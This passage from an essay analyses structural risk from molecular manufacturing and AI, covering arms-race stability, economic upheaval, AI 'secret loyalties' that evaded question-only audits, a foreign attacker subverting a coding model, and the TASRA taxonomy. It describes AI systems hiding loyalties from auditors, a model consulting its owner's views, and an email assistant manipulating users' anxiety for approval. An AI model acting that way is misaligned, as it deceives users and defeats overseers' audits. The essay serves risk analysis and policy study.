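An arms race is unstable if a country can gain a significant advantage by surging ahead. It is stable if rivals would match any increase and small differences between arsenals hardly matter. During the Cold War, for example, a few hundred extra warheads made little difference once each side could destroy the other.

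Gubrud thought self-copying factories would remove that stability. He supposed that they could double in number about every 15 minutes. If T is the doubling time and one country starts its build-up later than its rival by a delay d, the rival leads by a factor of

2^(d/T)

A country that starts an hour late would therefore face 16 times as many factories as it has. If doubling took a month, an hour's delay would leave it only about 0.1 per cent behind. Gubrud thought that a lead of only a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack, so neither country could safely wait to see what the other did. Both might use up the available matter and energy within hours or days.

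If nobody attacked first, the latecomer would catch up once its rival ran out of materials. But that prospect makes the short period before then more dangerous. Gubrud described how a weaker country that began building in secret, got ahead and was then discovered might feel compelled to use its advantage before losing it.

A crisis is unstable if whoever moves first gains a significant advantage in the fighting that follows. Missile submarines made the Cold War more stable because they could hide in the ocean and retaliate after an attack. Gubrud expected vast numbers of tiny sensors to make it impossible to hide anything as large as a submarine. Opposing weapons would also mingle in the oceans and in orbit, and the more of them there were, the closer each would be to an enemy weapon.

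As that distance shrank, so would the time needed for an attack. Even if the victim programmed its weapons to hit back automatically, an attacker that struck everywhere at once could destroy many of them before a warning arrived, because the warning could not travel faster than light and relaying it would add delay. Each side would know that both were vulnerable, so even a government that wanted peace might strike first because it feared an attack.

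Nuclear weapons are the main difficulty for this argument. Gubrud wrote that large numbers of them "ought to serve as a sufficient deterrent", whatever happened at sea or in orbit. But he argued that machines could dig deep shelters for whole populations and produce interceptors in almost any number, which might make a nuclear war look winnable. The same technology could also make millions of warheads, however, and he left open whether leaders would stay calm. His conclusion that deterrence "will become obsolete" is stronger than his argument supports.

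His forecast is also untested. Kosal wrote in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that the predicted class of weapons able to alter the geopolitical landscape "remains to be realized".

A first strike is a deliberate use of technology to harm people, so a war that began with one would be abuse by the nanotechnology advocates' definition. But replacing one hostile leader would not remove the danger. Gubrud wrote that even without ill will, separate armed forces within reach of each other contain "the germ of a possible confrontation". He therefore wanted states to agree to a treaty against weapons in orbit, and to inspections that could show nobody was preparing a huge build-up. He thought they should do this in peacetime, because a serious crisis would probably make them withdraw from a weak agreement.

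### Economic upheaval

Molecular manufacturing could also do harm without weapons. Gubrud expected local production to replace most international trade, and wages to stop being the basis of the economy. City populations would lose their jobs, and countries that live by selling labour or raw materials would lose their place in the world market. He feared that demagogues would exploit the insecurity. The factories causing this disruption would be working perfectly, and their owners might only want cheaper goods.

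In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, 2005), Phoenix's colleague Treder connected this upheaval to war. He argued that countries that can make everything they need have less reason to stay on good terms with their neighbours, and may spend their new productive capacity on arms. Gubrud had made the same connection, and expected countries to compete for newly accessible resources at sea and in space. But trade does not reliably prevent war, since the powers that fought in 1914 had traded heavily with one another.

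Gubrud extended the argument to AI, writing that information technology alone might lead to "essentially the same dilemmas" even if nobody ever built an assembler. He thought countries had been limited in how fast they could arm because people get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight. Artificial general intelligence, a term he used himself, would remove that limit by running mines, factories and weapons.

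One document therefore applied the structural argument to both technologies, but AI researchers did not necessarily get it from there. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not mention nanotechnology, and like Gubrud they drew on the theory of nuclear deterrence, which is a more likely source.

### Whose intention counts

Other cases combine malice, malfunction and competition. For example, an AI developer might secretly make a system loyal to himself. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) says a model has a secret loyalty when its outputs or actions advance a particular actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. That actor could be a foreign state or an executive at an AI company. Researchers have trained narrow loyalties like this into openly available models, and auditors who could only question the models failed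 to find them.

If an executive secretly makes his company's AI system loyal to himself, the classification depends on who counts as the developer. If the company is the developer, the system is working against the developer's intent and hiding it, which is misalignment in DeepMind's sense. If the executive is the developer, the system is doing exactly what he wants. The executive's intention matters most, because it explains why the system behaves as it does. In the nanotechnology debate this would be abuse.

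To everyone else, though, the system would look misaligned, so the remedies draw on those for both misuse and misalignment. In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same work, Kwon and colleagues recommend that developers restrict access to the training process, including for executives, and test whether their models favour particular people or organisations. They also want governments to buy AI from several suppliers and to get their testing tools from someone other than the company being tested. Better methods of making AI obey would not help, because the problem is that the AI obeys the wrong person.

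A reader of *AI-enabled coups*, a post about how a small group could use AI to seize power, suggested that the remedies should resemble those for a takeover by AI itself. The reader also imagined a more cynical response, in which leaders put their own allies in charge of AI laboratories. This is a good reason to have outside auditors, because people who fear secret loyalty to someone else may be tempted to secure it for themselves.

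Outsiders also cannot always tell what anyone intended. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company said this was unintended and came from the model knowing who had made it. If so, it was misalignment, but if somebody had arranged it without telling users, it would have been a secret loyalty. The company would need to disclose and correct the behaviour in either case, but the difference affects who is to blame and whether to investigate the staff as well as the training.

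A second case is a model that an outsider has corrupted. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They imagine a foreign intelligence service that corrupts a system used to write much of America's software. Once the corruption is discovered, nobody can tell safe code from unsafe, and engineers have to rewrite years of work.

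The attacker's intention matters here, and both the developer and the user are victims. DeepMind's definition of misuse, in which a user instructs the system to do harm, does not fit well because the attacker may never use the finished system. Brundage and his colleagues' 2018 definition of malicious use fits because it includes tampering with someone else's AI.

A developer's good intentions would not solve this problem, and neither would a model's willingness to refuse bad requests. Banerjee and Aarne recommend securing the computers used to train models, checking the training data, examining finished models and monitoring them in use. Monitoring would help whatever had gone wrong, while securing the computers specifically addresses tampering. They also list misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers, so one misaligned system could corrupt another. They doubt that market incentives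 alone will get the necessary research funded, so even this case is partly structural.

Competition between careful companies is the most clearly structural of the three. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies can finish testing their systems or release them early. If both finish testing, each earns 10. If only one releases early, it earns 15 and the other earns 2. If both release early, each earns 6. Each company earns more by releasing early, whatever the other does. So both release early and earn 6 each instead of 10, and the public gets two poorly tested systems.

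Neither company intends harm, and punishing one engineer would not change the incentives. The remedy has to bind both companies, for example through a testing requirement, or liability large enough to make early release unprofitable. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the biggest obstacle to such rules within a country is usually regulators' lack of resources and competence. Countries also have no common authority to enforce rules between them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from their speed, but those adversaries could easily reason the same way.

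### Classification by accountability

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of AI's risks to society, asked whose actions lead to a risk, whether those people act as one, and whether they act deliberately. The answers give six types. The last column below applies them to nanotechnology, which Critch and Russell did not discuss:

| Type | Example from AI | Nearest equivalent in nanotechnology |
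|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Trading programs from many firms interact and crash a market | An arms race that no government wanted |
| Bigger than expected | Artificial hate speech, written to test a filter, leaks onto the internet | An industrial replicator escapes from its tank |
| Worse than expected | An email assistant learns that making users anxious wins their approval | A machine released to clean up pollution harms wildlife |
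| Wilful indifference | A company keeps a profitable product despite signs that it harms users | A laboratory builds an omnivorous replicator, knowing its safeguards may fail |
| Criminal weaponization | Somebody makes delivery drones carry explosives | A blackmailer threatens to release grey goo |
| State weaponization | Armed drones kill large numbers of people | A government fills an arsenal in days |

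The 2010 market crash is a real case of this kind of harm. Trading programs from different companies wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, though people later reversed the damage. No single company was mainly responsible.

The category of wilful indifference covers the reckless builder, whom the nanotechnology advocates counted as an abuser and AI researchers usually count under misalignment. In Critch and Russell's fictional example, automated testing leads a company to win customers by making them cause problems for one another that only its tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company never finds a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. An outside auditor cannot understand the system well enough to find fault, and no law requires the company to make it understandable. The proposed remedies are industry standards, regular examination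 of a product's effects on its users, and AI systems whose decisions people can interpret, intended to make it harder for a company to ignore the harm it causes.

The indifference type is harder to apply to a company that cares about the harm but releases its system because a rival will release one. Like an indifferent company, it knows the risk, but holding back alone might achieve little. Critch and Russell also say that indifference makes outcomes that are larger or worse than expected more likely, so it is partly a cause of other types of harm and not a separate kind of event.

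Their questions are about people, so misalignment has no category of its own, and they discuss it mainly under "worse than expected". The classification is therefore more useful for assigning responsibility than for finding out whether a machine is hiding its aims.

### Whether so broad a category guides action

One objection to the concept of structural risk is that almost every harm has incentives behind it, including harms caused by burglars, careless engineers and ambitious dictators. A category that included all of them would not help a government decide where to begin. Rohin Shah warned in his exchange with Krueger that it could also provide an excuse.

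Critch and Russell consider a classification of risks useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. They give the example of dividing all risks by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month, which would cover every risk but be of no use.

By that standard, the term "structural" is useless if it covers every incentive problem. It is much more useful when limited to harms that no single actor could have prevented by behaving differently. This narrower definition excludes the burglar and probably the Uber crash, and includes Gubrud's arms race. Under it, harms from the same industry can be structural at one time and not at another. If two AI companies are level, one that delays its release may achieve nothing except losing the market to the other. If one is far ahead, it has time to wait and cannot fairly blame competition for an early release.

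The narrow definition also changes what people should do. An engineer can encrypt a replicator's blueprint without anyone's permission, but ending an arms race takes collective action. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list what such action needs: a shared definition of the problem, agreed limits, the technical means to monitor them, and the political means to punish violations. A government can check a proposal against that list. For instance, a ban on weapons in orbit would be much easier to monitor than a promise not to hurry AI research.

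The objection is stronger against the largest proposals. Critch and Russell want institutions to watch how algorithms interact across the whole world economy, and expect this to require a new discipline combining control theory, economics, law and political theory. They do not settle who would run such an institution or when it should intervene. They are more specific in proposing that companies report their use of very large amounts of computing, much as they already report their use of money.

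Governments have sometimes solved problems of this kind. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. The protocol is still in force, but the treaty ended in 2002 when the United States withdrew.
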